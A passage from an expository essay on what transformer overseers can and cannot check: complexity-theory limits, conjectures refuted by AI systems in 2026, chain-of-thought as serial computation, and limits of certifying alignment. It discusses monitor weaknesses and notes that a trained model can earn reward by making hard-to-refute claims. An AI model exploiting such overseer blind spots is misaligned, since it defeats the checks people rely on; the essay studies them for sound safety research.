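The same argument works if the layer checks a claim, as an overseer would, instead of answering a question. Suppose the last line claims that the employer of the author of X is Y, and the layer gives its verdict at a final token that is the same for every claim. Two lists of employers again produce the same message but give different employers for some author $z$. Let $z$ be the author of X, and let Y be the employer of $z$ on one of the lists. The claim is true for that list and false for the other, but the layer gives the same verdict for both. So the 32-head layer gives the wrong verdict on some claim once there are 5,335 authors.

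In this setting, though, even "$z$ works at Y" is too hard. The final token contains no names, so the layer can't use them to choose its scores. Peng and colleagues make the same point about questions that need only one lookup.

A second layer removes this limitation, because the first layer can copy the author's name to the position of X and the second can then look up the employer. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) uses the same communication problem to prove a similar bound for a single layer of a state-space model.

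### Pairs and triples

Peng and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky about finding numbers in a list that add up to zero modulo a large number $M$. One attention layer can find such pairs, but it can find such triples only if its size grows with the length of the list.

The proof uses another communication problem. Alice and Bob each have a list of $n$ bits and want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same place. If Alice sends Bob a single message, it needs $n$ bits. Bob's list could have just one 1, in any place, so her message has to let him work out every bit on her list.

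One way to turn this problem into matching triples starts with the number 1. For each place $i$, Alice adds $2i$ to the list if her bit is 1, and Bob adds $M - 1 - 2i$ if his bit is 1. Each adds 0 otherwise. If both have a 1 in place $i$, then

$$1 + 2i + (M - 1 - 2i) = M,$$

so the opening 1 belongs to a matching triple. As long as $M$ is larger than $4n+2$, no other combination completes a triple with it. A layer that decides at the first position whether such a triple exists receives only $H(d+1)p$ bits about Alice's numbers, so it fails when $n$ is larger than that.

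Pairs are easy because the first number determines the second. Alice only has to say whether she has the second number, which takes one bit.

### Several layers

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit on function composition for transformers with several layers of soft attention, again without relying on a conjecture. The limit applies to *decoders*, transformers in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Most language models are decoders.

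The task is a longer chain of lookups. Suppose a document has three tables, which list each department's budget in each year, then each author's department in each year, then the author of each report. The question on the last line is what the 2025 budget is for the department where the author of X worked in 2020. The lookups run backwards through the document, from the third table to the first. At a token in the second table, a model could look up a department's budget in advance, but the years to use are given only in the last line.

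Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with $L$ layers can't do $L$ such lookups if

$$Hdp \le n^{1/2^{4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the input. A narrow decoder with $L+1$ layers can. The proof treats groups of tokens as people standing in a line, with each layer as one round of messages. It finds many versions of the earlier tables that produce the same messages, and shows that some of them have different answers.

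The theorem also allows the number of layers to grow, up to roughly $\log \log n$. A decoder with a fixed number of layers, fixed width and logarithmic precision therefore can't follow chains of this kind whose length grows slowly with the document. This limit on what the decoder can represent doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about TC0.

However, the theorem applies only at enormous lengths. For 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, $Hdp = 2^{16}$, so with three layers $n$ must be at least $2^{65{,}536}$. Three layers may well fail at much shorter lengths, but the proof doesn't show it.

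The proof also depends on tokens being unable to attend to later tokens. In an *encoder*, where every token can attend to every other, tokens in the tables can attend to the years in the last line and start combining lookups, so about $\log L$ layers are enough. Chen and colleagues show that proving comparable limits for encoders would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives another bound that needs no conjecture. It applies to idealized transformers that have any fixed number of layers and use position only through local and periodic patterns. If Alice has the first half of a text of $2N$ symbols and Bob has the second, about $\log N$ bits from Alice are enough for Bob to compute everything the transformer does in the second half. He would need about $N$ bits to check whether the two halves are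 identical, so these transformers can't do that check. An ordinary program can do it easily, and a transformer outside the idealization could do it by having each position in the second half attend to the matching position in the first.

### Limits that need two classes to differ

The limits on a single pass for tracking swaps, connectivity and circular lemmas still rest on conjectures. The table gives the weakest assumption each limit requires.

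| Property a single pass cannot represent | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final order of five items after a series of swaps | TC0 ≠ NC1 | No known proof |
| Connection by two-way links | TC0 ≠ L | No known proof |
| Loops, and reachability by one-way links | TC0 ≠ NL | No known proof |
| Consequences of if-then rules | TC0 ≠ P | No known proof |

Each class contains the one in the row above, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would establish all four limits. A proof that the two are equal would remove only the limit on swaps, because TC0 could still be smaller than L, NL or P.

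Peng and colleagues get some of these limits from a different conjecture, that L ≠ NL. They show directly that a program with logarithmic memory can simulate any fixed number of transformer layers. The program recomputes each number in a layer's output whenever the next layer uses it, instead of storing them all, which takes more time but little memory. If L ≠ NL, such a transformer therefore can't decide every case of *2-SAT*, which asks whether a set of rules like "at least one of these two permissions must be off" can all hold at once. Since L contains TC0, L ≠ NL implies TC0 ≠ NL, so L ≠ NL is the riskier of the two assumptions.

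AI systems have settled many open problems in complexity theory since September 2026, so we can't assume these conjectures are still open. The October list of theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* has 40 groups of papers. One group proves that random choices don't add to what programs with logarithmic memory can decide, but none separates TC0 from NC1 or L. This is only weak evidence about whether the conjectures are true, since OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried, according to Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

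In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. It concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which could be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication, described in Bill Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), is also for arithmetic circuits, so the same caution applies. Fortnow wrote on 3 December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that P versus NP was still open and that nobody had a good approach to it. None of these posts mentions a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 or L.

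Experts' belief in a conjecture is weaker evidence than it seemed a year ago. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published two-year-old notes on why he believed several conjectures. He believed P ≠ NP partly because all attempts to disprove it had failed, but also because a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which is hard to believe. He knew of no comparable reason to believe three conjectures about exact running times, and all three turned out in October to be false.

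TC0 ≠ NC1 has the kind of support that those three lacked. Barrington's theorem implies that if constant-depth threshold circuits could follow five items through a series of swaps, they could solve every problem in NC1. This makes TC0 ≠ NC1 a safer assumption, though still unproved. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutations, then raising it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

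### The October 2026 refutations

*3SUM* asks whether any three of $n$ whole numbers add up to zero. *All-pairs shortest paths* asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook algorithms take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, and two conjectures held that no algorithm could lower these exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model found the original proof.

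Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's theorem about matching triples is unconditional. Their task is a version of 3SUM, but they proved the theorem by counting bits, without assuming that 3SUM is slow to solve.

The other refuted conjectures concern *k-SAT*. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a set of rules, each requiring at least one of $k$ statements to hold. The *exponential time hypothesis* is that 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. The strong form is that for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in $2^{(1-\epsilon)n}$ steps, so as $k$ grows, one can't do much better than trying all $2^n$ assignments.

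Fortnow describes OpenAI's refutation of both in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed $k$ and $m$ rules, the new algorithm takes

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $cn$ for any $c > 0$, so both hypotheses are false. Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards, and simpler ones followed, including an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

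### Attention and document similarity

Several theorems about the running time of attention rely on the strong hypothesis. Attention compares every token with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the input length. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that, if the strong hypothesis holds, no algorithm can accurately approximate attention in $n^{2-\epsilon}$ steps once the numbers in its inputs are large enough. In 2024, Alman and Hantao Yu showed that a transformer can find the most or least similar pair among $n$ documents but that, under a similar assumption, no method with truly subquadratic running time can. That would rule out faster architectures such as state-space models for an overseer that has to compare every part of a long output with every other part.

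The *orthogonal vectors* problem links satisfiability to document similarity. The task is to decide whether, among $n$ lists of zeros and ones, some pair never has a 1 in the same place. If each list records which topics a document covers, this means deciding whether some pair of documents has no topic in common.

To solve a satisfiability problem with $v$ variables this way, we split the variables into two halves, each with $2^{v/2}$ possible assignments. For each assignment, we write a list with one entry per rule, which is 0 if the assignment alone satisfies the rule and 1 if it doesn't. Two assignments, one from each half, together satisfy every rule exactly when their lists never have a 1 in the same place. There are about $N = 2^{v/2}$ lists, so an algorithm that finds such a pair in $N^{2-\epsilon}$ steps would solve satisfiability in about $2^{(1-\epsilon/2)v}$ steps.

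Under the strong hypothesis, no fast satisfiability algorithm could exist, which implied that orthogonal vectors has no truly subquadratic algorithm. Now that the hypothesis no longer holds, that argument doesn't prove the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, as Fortnow says of everything that followed from the two hypotheses. The reduction turns satisfiability problems into lists of vectors, so it doesn't show how to use a fast satisfiability algorithm to compare arbitrary lists quickly.

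One can also assume directly that orthogonal vectors has no truly subquadratic algorithm when the lists are longer than any constant times $\log n$. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) calls this the OV conjecture. For lists of length $c \log n$, it cites an algorithm that takes $n^{2 - 1/O(\log c)}$ steps, so the saving shrinks as $c$ grows. The OV conjecture isn't among the many hypotheses that Alman and Vassilevska Williams say their algorithm refutes. If the conjecture holds, so does the limit on finding the least similar pair of documents, but the strong hypothesis no longer supports the conjecture.

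### How large the inputs must be

None of the new algorithms would help with a problem of realistic size. Even ignoring constant factors, an algorithm that takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps becomes twice as fast as one that takes $n^2$ only at $n = 2^{1250}$, where $n^{0.0008} = 2$. For shortest paths, the corresponding size is $2^{2000}$ points.

The satisfiability algorithm needs far larger inputs before it stops being an exhaustive search. Szeider calculated the thresholds in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). The version in the main text tries every assignment when there are fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the stated running time, does so for inputs with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large. Szeider's figures apply only to OpenAI's algorithm,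 so the later proofs may have different thresholds.

Even in theory, the algorithm isn't efficient in the P versus NP sense, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. It also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives no improvement for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

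## How depth and written reasoning extend what can be checked

The limits on following swaps and finding circular lemmas apply to a single pass through a fixed number of layers. An overseer can do more operations in sequence if it has more layers, or if it writes out its reasoning and reads it back. A few dozen layers are enough to find loops in fairly large networks. With enough written reasoning, a transformer can in principle check any property that an efficient program can check.

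### Finding loops by repeated doubling

In the circular document of four lemmas, Lemma 1 cites Lemma 2, which cites Lemma 3, which cites Lemma 4, which cites Lemma 1. Someone who follows the citations one at a time gets back to Lemma 1 after four steps. Two rounds are enough if each round handles all the lemmas at once:

| Start | After 1 citation | After 2 citations | After 4 citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
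| Lemma 1 | Lemma 2 | Lemma 3 | Lemma 1 |
| Lemma 2 | Lemma 3 | Lemma 4 | Lemma 2 |
| Lemma 3 | Lemma 4 | Lemma 1 | Lemma 3 |
| Lemma 4 | Lemma 1 | Lemma 2 | Lemma 4 |

Each column after the first comes from applying the previous column twice. For example, following two citations from Lemma 1 leads to Lemma 3, and following two more from Lemma 3 leads to Lemma 1, so following four from Lemma 1 leads back to Lemma 1.

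If lemmas can cite several others, we need an entry for every pair of points. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if some path of at most $2^\ell$ arrows leads from $i$ to $j$. A path twice as long has a midpoint $k$, so

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

In a network of $n$ points, the shortest path between two points has at most $n-1$ arrows. So $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds are enough to decide reachability for every pair, which is 10 rounds for 1,024 points and 20 for a million.

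*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs a transformer that works this way. Its input lists the $n^2$ entries of the table of arrows, followed by $n^3$ blank padding tokens, one for each triple $(i,k,j)$. In the first layer of each round, every padding token looks up $B_\ell(i,k)$ and $B_\ell(k,j)$ and records whether both are true. In the second, every pair $(i,j)$ averages these records over all $k$, and the average is above zero exactly when some midpoint works. With 17 layers of preparation and one to read off the answer, the total is $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers.

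It follows that $d$ layers are enough for every network with at most $2^{(d-20)/2}$ points:

| Layers | Points guaranteed |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ |
| 60 | $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ |
| 80 | $2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ |

This is consistent with the limit on fixed depth, because for any number of layers there are larger networks that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Minsky guessed that detecting connectedness takes about as many layers as the picture has points, because he thought a network without loops couldn't do the necessary recursion. A picture of a million squares would then need about a million layers. If we treat black squares as points and link adjacent ones, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only 58 layers to decide whether two given squares are connected. Its last round covers every pair of squares, so testing the whole picture would take only a little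 more depth. The depth is so much smaller because attention can join two long paths in one step. If information could move only one square per layer, Minsky's figure would be about right. The construction needs a very wide network, though, because a million squares form $10^{18}$ triples.

Width would also stop an actual overseer from using this construction. An input cap of 256,000 tokens leaves room for only 63 points, which need just 30 layers. The construction also requires a table of arrows instead of prose. Some of its attention heads attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which most language models can't do.

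### Whether fewer layers would do

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) compares a transformer to a group of computers that each hold a small share of the input and exchange messages in rounds. It shows that a transformer can simulate $R$ rounds with $R+1$ layers, and that the computers can simulate $L$ layers in a number of rounds proportional to $L$. Known algorithms for such computers can therefore be converted into transformers that find the connected pieces of a network. The number of layers is proportional to $\log D$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two connected points, so few layers are enough for a large network if its connected points are all within a few links of each other.

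The comparison also suggests that logarithmic depth is necessary. Suppose one network is a single ring of $N$ points and another is two rings of $N/2$ points each. Every point has two neighbors in both cases, so small neighborhoods look the same, much as in Minsky and Papert's four pictures. Researchers in distributed computing conjecture that telling the two networks apart takes a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$. If so, according to *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024), a transformer needs a number of layers proportional to $\log N$, unless its hidden lists grow in proportion to the input or it has more than polynomially many padding tokens.

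Width is generally a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input. They also trained transformers to track a sequence of rearrangements of five items and recorded how far each model got while staying at least 95% accurate. Adding about five layers doubled the length the best models could handle, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements. In a similar experiment by He and colleagues, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track of about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements.

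However, logarithmic depth is probably not enough to solve every problem in P. A network whose number of layers grows with $\log n$, or with any fixed power of it, can't solve P-complete problems, such as finding what follows from a list of if-then rules, unless every problem in P has an equally fast parallel algorithm, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Developers have also been adding layers slowly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much sequential computation a model can do without passing through a readable step. Across open-weight models, this measure closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years.

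### Written reasoning as extra passes

When a language model writes a token, it reads that token back on its next pass. A judge with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform about 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this to support monitoring written reasoning. It formalizes the argument that a standard transformer can't do a sufficiently long sequential computation without writing some of it down. People can therefore read at least part of any long check that a judge carries out.

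The judge can track the five balls from the earlier example by writing down their order after every swap. To write each new order, it needs only the previous order and the next swap, and it can look up both with attention. A thousand swaps therefore take a thousand short entries but no extra layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) extends this method to arbitrary programs, represented as Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote in one step, the direction it moved and its new internal state. To read a cell, the transformer uses attention to retrieve the latest token that changed it, so it never has to write out the whole tape. Simulating $t$ steps therefore takes $t$ tokens, plus those for the answer.

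The power of written steps also has an upper limit, because an ordinary program can simulate a transformer that reads $n$ tokens and writes $t$ more. The simulation takes $n+t$ passes, each over at most $n+t$ positions, so its running time is about $(n+t)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $t$ is polynomial in $n$, so is the running time. Together, the two simulations show that transformers with polynomially many written steps can decide exactly the problems in P.

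| Written steps on an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Nothing outside TC0 | Majority |
| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can track, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time | Final order of five items |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Also reachability by one-way links | Loops among lemmas |
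| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P | Consequences of if-then rules |

The constructions in the lower three rows assume idealized attention and a slightly modified normalization step. They show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

A logarithmic number of layers is enough for reachability, but a logarithmic number of written steps, as in the first row, keeps a model within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper gives this limit, which is stronger than the limit of L in their 2023 paper. With a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many texts of logarithmic length, so a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. Ten tokens also carry much less information than ten rounds of layers, which can update a table with an entry for every pair of points.

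Simulating a Turing machine is a slow way to run most algorithms, because the machine has to move along its tape to reach a stored value. An algorithm that takes $t$ steps on an ordinary computer can take about $t^2$ on a Turing machine. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers can avoid most of this slowdown by writing each change to memory as an address and a value. For a standard set of instructions and an input of length $n$, they use at most about $t \log^2(n+t)$ tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a million-step check would take about 400 million tokens instead of a trillion. The transformer must have a width that grows slowly with the input, reason in lists of numbers instead of words, or have an added recurrent layer.

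### What happens when the reasoning is missing

The benefit comes from what the model writes. When He and colleagues trained their small transformers to write the running result after each rearrangement, the models made no errors at any length up to 128. Replacing the written results with filler lowered accuracy to about 1 in 60, which is chance with 60 possible results. Filler gives the model more positions to compute with but no additional sequential steps. Models trained to write only every second result, or fewer, also stayed at chance.

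He and colleagues ran similar tests on open-weight reasoning models. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by as much as 82 points on the harder AIME competition. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as removing the reasoning. Sentence order matters little because the finished reasoning usually states the answer, and the model only has to find the right sentence.

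### How many steps particular checks need

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that parity, multiplication, finding a median and reachability require written reasoning whose length grows at least in proportion to the input's. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, but it applies only to hard attention, which copies a single position instead of averaging over several.

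The proof starts with Hahn's method, which fixes a small fraction of the input bits so that every number inside the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing a few more bits determines the first written token, and a few more determine each token after that. If the reasoning is much shorter than the input, the whole reasoning and the verdict can be determined this way while most of the input is still free to change. But changing any single free bit changes the parity, so the network can't compute parity with reasoning that short.

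In experiments with ordinary attention, transformers learned to compute parity on strings of up to 500 bits when they wrote down the running parity at least every three bits or so, but failed when the gaps were larger.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) makes a different simplifying assumption. Wherever the text is split in two, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individually chosen tokens can pass from the earlier part to the later part for each token the model writes. Under this assumption, the number of reasoning tokens needed for majority and matching triples grows at least in proportion to the length of the list, and the number needed for reachability grows at least in proportion to the number of arrows.

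The two simplifications lead to different results for parity, which needs no written reasoning in Tomlinson and colleagues' model because one bit is enough to summarize the earlier part of the input. Both also differ from the circuit analysis on majority, which attention can compute by averaging. These lower bounds are therefore best treated as predictions to test in experiments on real models.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, with problems of size 5 to 101. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy soon fell to chance on all three tasks as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. When they told the model to reason in its answer using exactly 50 or 100 words, accuracy only partly recovered. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect on triples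 and reachability even at size 101. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triples problems of size 101, far more than the theory requires.

### A document of 1,024 lemmas

Suppose a document has 1,024 lemmas in scrambled order, and each cites at most one other. A judge that reasons in writing can check for circular citations by starting at any lemma and writing down its number, then the number of the lemma it cites, and so on. If the chain returns to a lemma already in it, the judge has found a loop. If the chain reaches a lemma that cites nothing, or one from an earlier chain, the judge starts a new chain from an unvisited lemma. It writes each lemma's number once, plus at most one repeat per chain, so 2,048 numbers are always enough, and each takes only one lookup. Tomlinson and colleagues show that following $k$ pointers takes $k$ tokens, however long the rest of the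 document is.

A judge that answers in a single pass can use doubling instead. After ten rounds, it has computed where each lemma's chain of citations leads after 1,024 steps. A chain without a loop has at most 1,023 citations, so if any chain is still going at that point, the document is circular. Sanford and colleagues show that a transformer can do $k$ lookups on a similar task in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, which is 12 layers for 1,024 lookups. Their lookups always go back to earlier text, but a lemma can also cite a later one, so the judge would need attention that runs in both directions.

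When lemmas can cite several others, both methods become more expensive:

| Citations per lemma | In writing | In layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most one | At most 2,048 lemma numbers | About 12 layers |
| Any number | On the order of a million tokens, in Tomlinson and colleagues' construction | 38 layers and about a billion padding tokens, in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction |

If the document grows to 2,048 lemmas, following single citations takes twice as much writing, while doubling takes only one more round. But developers have to choose the number of layers before they train the model. A judge that reasons in writing can keep the same weights and write more for a longer document.

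### One long judgment or many short ones

Long reasoning is slow, so a developer might prefer to run many short judgments at once and take a vote. This works well if each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If 11 such judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if each judge is right only 50% of the time because it has too few reasoning steps, the majority is also right only 50% of the time.

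A vote among judges also has the same form as Minsky and Papert's machines. Suppose each judge can look up at most $k$ places in the output, choosing each place based on what it has already read. We can write a judge's verdict as a sum of tests that each read at most $k$ places, with one test for every series of lookups that ends in acceptance. The vote adds up these sums and compares the total with a threshold. If the property has order greater than $k$, the vote will be wrong on at least one output, however many judges there are.

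Mirtaheri and colleagues, whose theorem about votes among constant-length chains appeared earlier, use a similar model to study longer chains. The judge can look up the neighbors of one point at a time. In their simplest network, two separate paths have $L$ links each, and the judge must determine which of two endpoints is on the same path as the start. $L-1$ lookups are always enough. With $(L-2)/2$ or fewer, the judge is right exactly half the time, whatever its strategy. For paths of 1,024 links, this means that 1,023 lookups guarantee a correct answer, while 511 give accuracy no better than chance.

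The second network has a series of junctions. A short route and a long one lead from each junction to the next, and some versions also have a dead end. A judge can fail through bad luck even if its budget exceeds the length of the shortest path. If the judge has to explore outward from the start and its budget is somewhat too small, the theorem implies that its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions, so a majority vote needs exponentially many judges.

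The experiments supported this. Small transformers trained to write out a full search, including wrong turns, solved even the largest of these networks every time, while those trained to write only the shortest path almost never found a valid one. On the largest networks, the shortest-path models succeeded about as often as a search that picks its turns at random, which takes the shortest path once in 768 attempts. At that rate, about 1,770 attempts are needed for a 90% chance of at least one success, and something still has to recognize the successful one.

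Three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. They needed about a thousand tokens of reasoning before their accuracy rose much above chance, and voting became useful only after that. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once the reasoning was long enough, running more attempts could be a better use of compute than lengthening each one. Their question-asking model is a heuristic, and they don't claim that the best balance between length and number of attempts is the same for other kinds of problem.

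### Claims that no feasible amount of reasoning settles

With polynomially many written steps, a judge can check everything in P, but nothing outside it. Suppose a model's output gives a round trip through 100 towns and claims that no shorter trip exists. A judge can easily add up the distances, but to confirm that the trip is the shortest, it has to rule out every other trip. Unless P = NP, no judge can do that on every map with polynomially many tokens, because a program that simulated such a judge could solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

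A standard exact method takes about $n^2 2^n$ steps for $n$ towns, which is roughly 400 million for 20 towns and $10^{34}$ for 100. The theorem only means that no method is fast on every map. Specialized programs find provably shortest trips on many large maps, so a particular claim may be easy to settle. A single shorter trip is enough to refute a false claim that a trip is shortest, but there may be no comparably short evidence for a true one.

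No amount of reasoning would let a judge decide every claim about what a program will do. Suppose a model outputs a program with the claim that the program will never delete the user's files. For any program $M$ that deletes no files, we can write a new program that runs $M$ and then deletes the files if $M$ finishes. The new program is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever. A judge that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones could therefore always tell which programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

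Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what a program computes, provided some programs have it and others don't. The theorem does not apply to properties of how a program is written, such as the number of states in its description (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a procedure can, in principle, check any one finite machine. But he points out that this can be infeasible, since a program with one kilobyte of memory has up to $2^{8192}$ memory states. He also argues that a system able to modify itself needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might adopt, and cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can confirm every true statement of this kind. That objection has less force for an overseer that judges one program with a fixed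 time limit, because the overseer can run the program to find out whether it finishes a given input within, say, a million steps.

### Certifying a whole system

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies similar theorems to the question of whether an AI system behaves acceptably on every possible input, which is much harder than judging one output. Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be *sound* (it never certifies a misaligned system), *complete* (it certifies every aligned system, for all inputs) and *tractable* (it runs in polynomial time) at once.

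One of Agarwal's two arguments is computational. For feedforward networks, it relies on a proof that checking certain simple requirements, such as whether the output stays within given bounds for a whole region of inputs, is NP-complete. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, it relies on Rice's theorem. Agarwal applies the NP-completeness result to any non-trivial alignment property, which is too broad. For example, whether a network's output is positive when all its inputs are zero is a non-trivial property, but it can be checked by running the network once. If P ≠ NP, the argument still holds for many requirements that matter in practice.

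The other argument is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when that number is above a threshold $\theta$. The system counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ behave differently only on inputs between those values, so a procedure that tests none of those inputs can't tell the two systems apart.

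This argument has a gap. Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the system, including its parameters $\theta$, but the proof counts only the inputs the procedure tests. A procedure that can read $\theta$ doesn't need to test any. The argument therefore applies only to procedures limited to observing behavior, and doesn't support Agarwal's claim that the obstacle would remain for every procedure if P = NP. The trilemma doesn't depend on this argument, because the computational argument alone rules out meeting all three conditions together.

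Giving up any one of them makes the other two achievable:

| Condition relaxed | What becomes possible | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tractability | Exact answers for bounded networks and simple requirements | Running time can grow exponentially |
| Completeness | Fast guarantees for a chosen set of inputs | No guarantee elsewhere, and some safe systems fail |
| Soundness | Estimates of the failure rate from tests | Rare failures and unfamiliar inputs |

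Agarwal illustrates the second row with a network of 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. A fast method that computes guaranteed bounds on the output certified parts of the square up to 49% of its area, but its bounds were too loose to decide for larger parts. Agarwal treats this as a failure of completeness, but doesn't establish that the network meets the requirement on the whole square, so not certifying it may have been correct. An exact solver could probably determine whether such a small network meets the requirement.

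Tests can give a useful estimate when a guarantee isn't available. If a system passes 3,000 independent random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 0.1%. These tests provide little evidence about how it handles inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail.

An overseer judging the claim "no shorter trip exists" has the same choices. It can search exhaustively, which works only for small or easy maps. If its search is limited, it can reject every claim it fails to confirm, which means rejecting some true claims, or accept every claim it fails to refute, which means accepting some false ones. Accepting by default is riskier when the verdicts serve as the training reward, because the trained model can get more reward by making claims that are hard to refute.

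## What training finds among the checks an overseer could represent

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with experiments on small trained transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that a task is easy. Many of the "easy" predictions rest on weights that researchers worked out by hand, which training may never reach. Training often finds a shortcut instead that gives the right answer on most training examples. An overseer can therefore score well in tests without performing the check its developers intended.

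### Why parity is hard to learn

Transformers can compute parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that one layer is not enough and constructs a four-layer transformer that would work at practical input lengths. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on parity, the models failed to fit even their training examples.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty using average sensitivity, which is $n$ for parity and about $\sqrt{n}$ for majority. Since flipping one bit of a long input has little effect on soft attention, something in the network has to magnify that effect. Layer normalization can do this, because it divides each list of numbers by its standard deviation, which may be very small. If $B$ is the combined magnification of all the layers and $s$ is the average sensitivity, Hahn and Rofin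 prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \ge \frac{s}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the right side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so longer inputs need larger weights or more magnification. For majority, it doesn't grow.

Magnification also makes a network fragile, because it amplifies small errors in the weights. Suppose a transformer outputs exactly $1$ or $-1$, and we move its weights a tiny distance in a random direction. On long inputs, the expected squared change in the output is at least about $s/n$, provided the network is wide relative to its depth. For parity, $s/n$ is 1, which is the same error as a model that always outputs 0. For majority, $s/n$ shrinks toward zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that the network is fragile. The weights that compute parity on long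 inputs are therefore isolated points, but training tends to settle in broad regions where small changes matter little.

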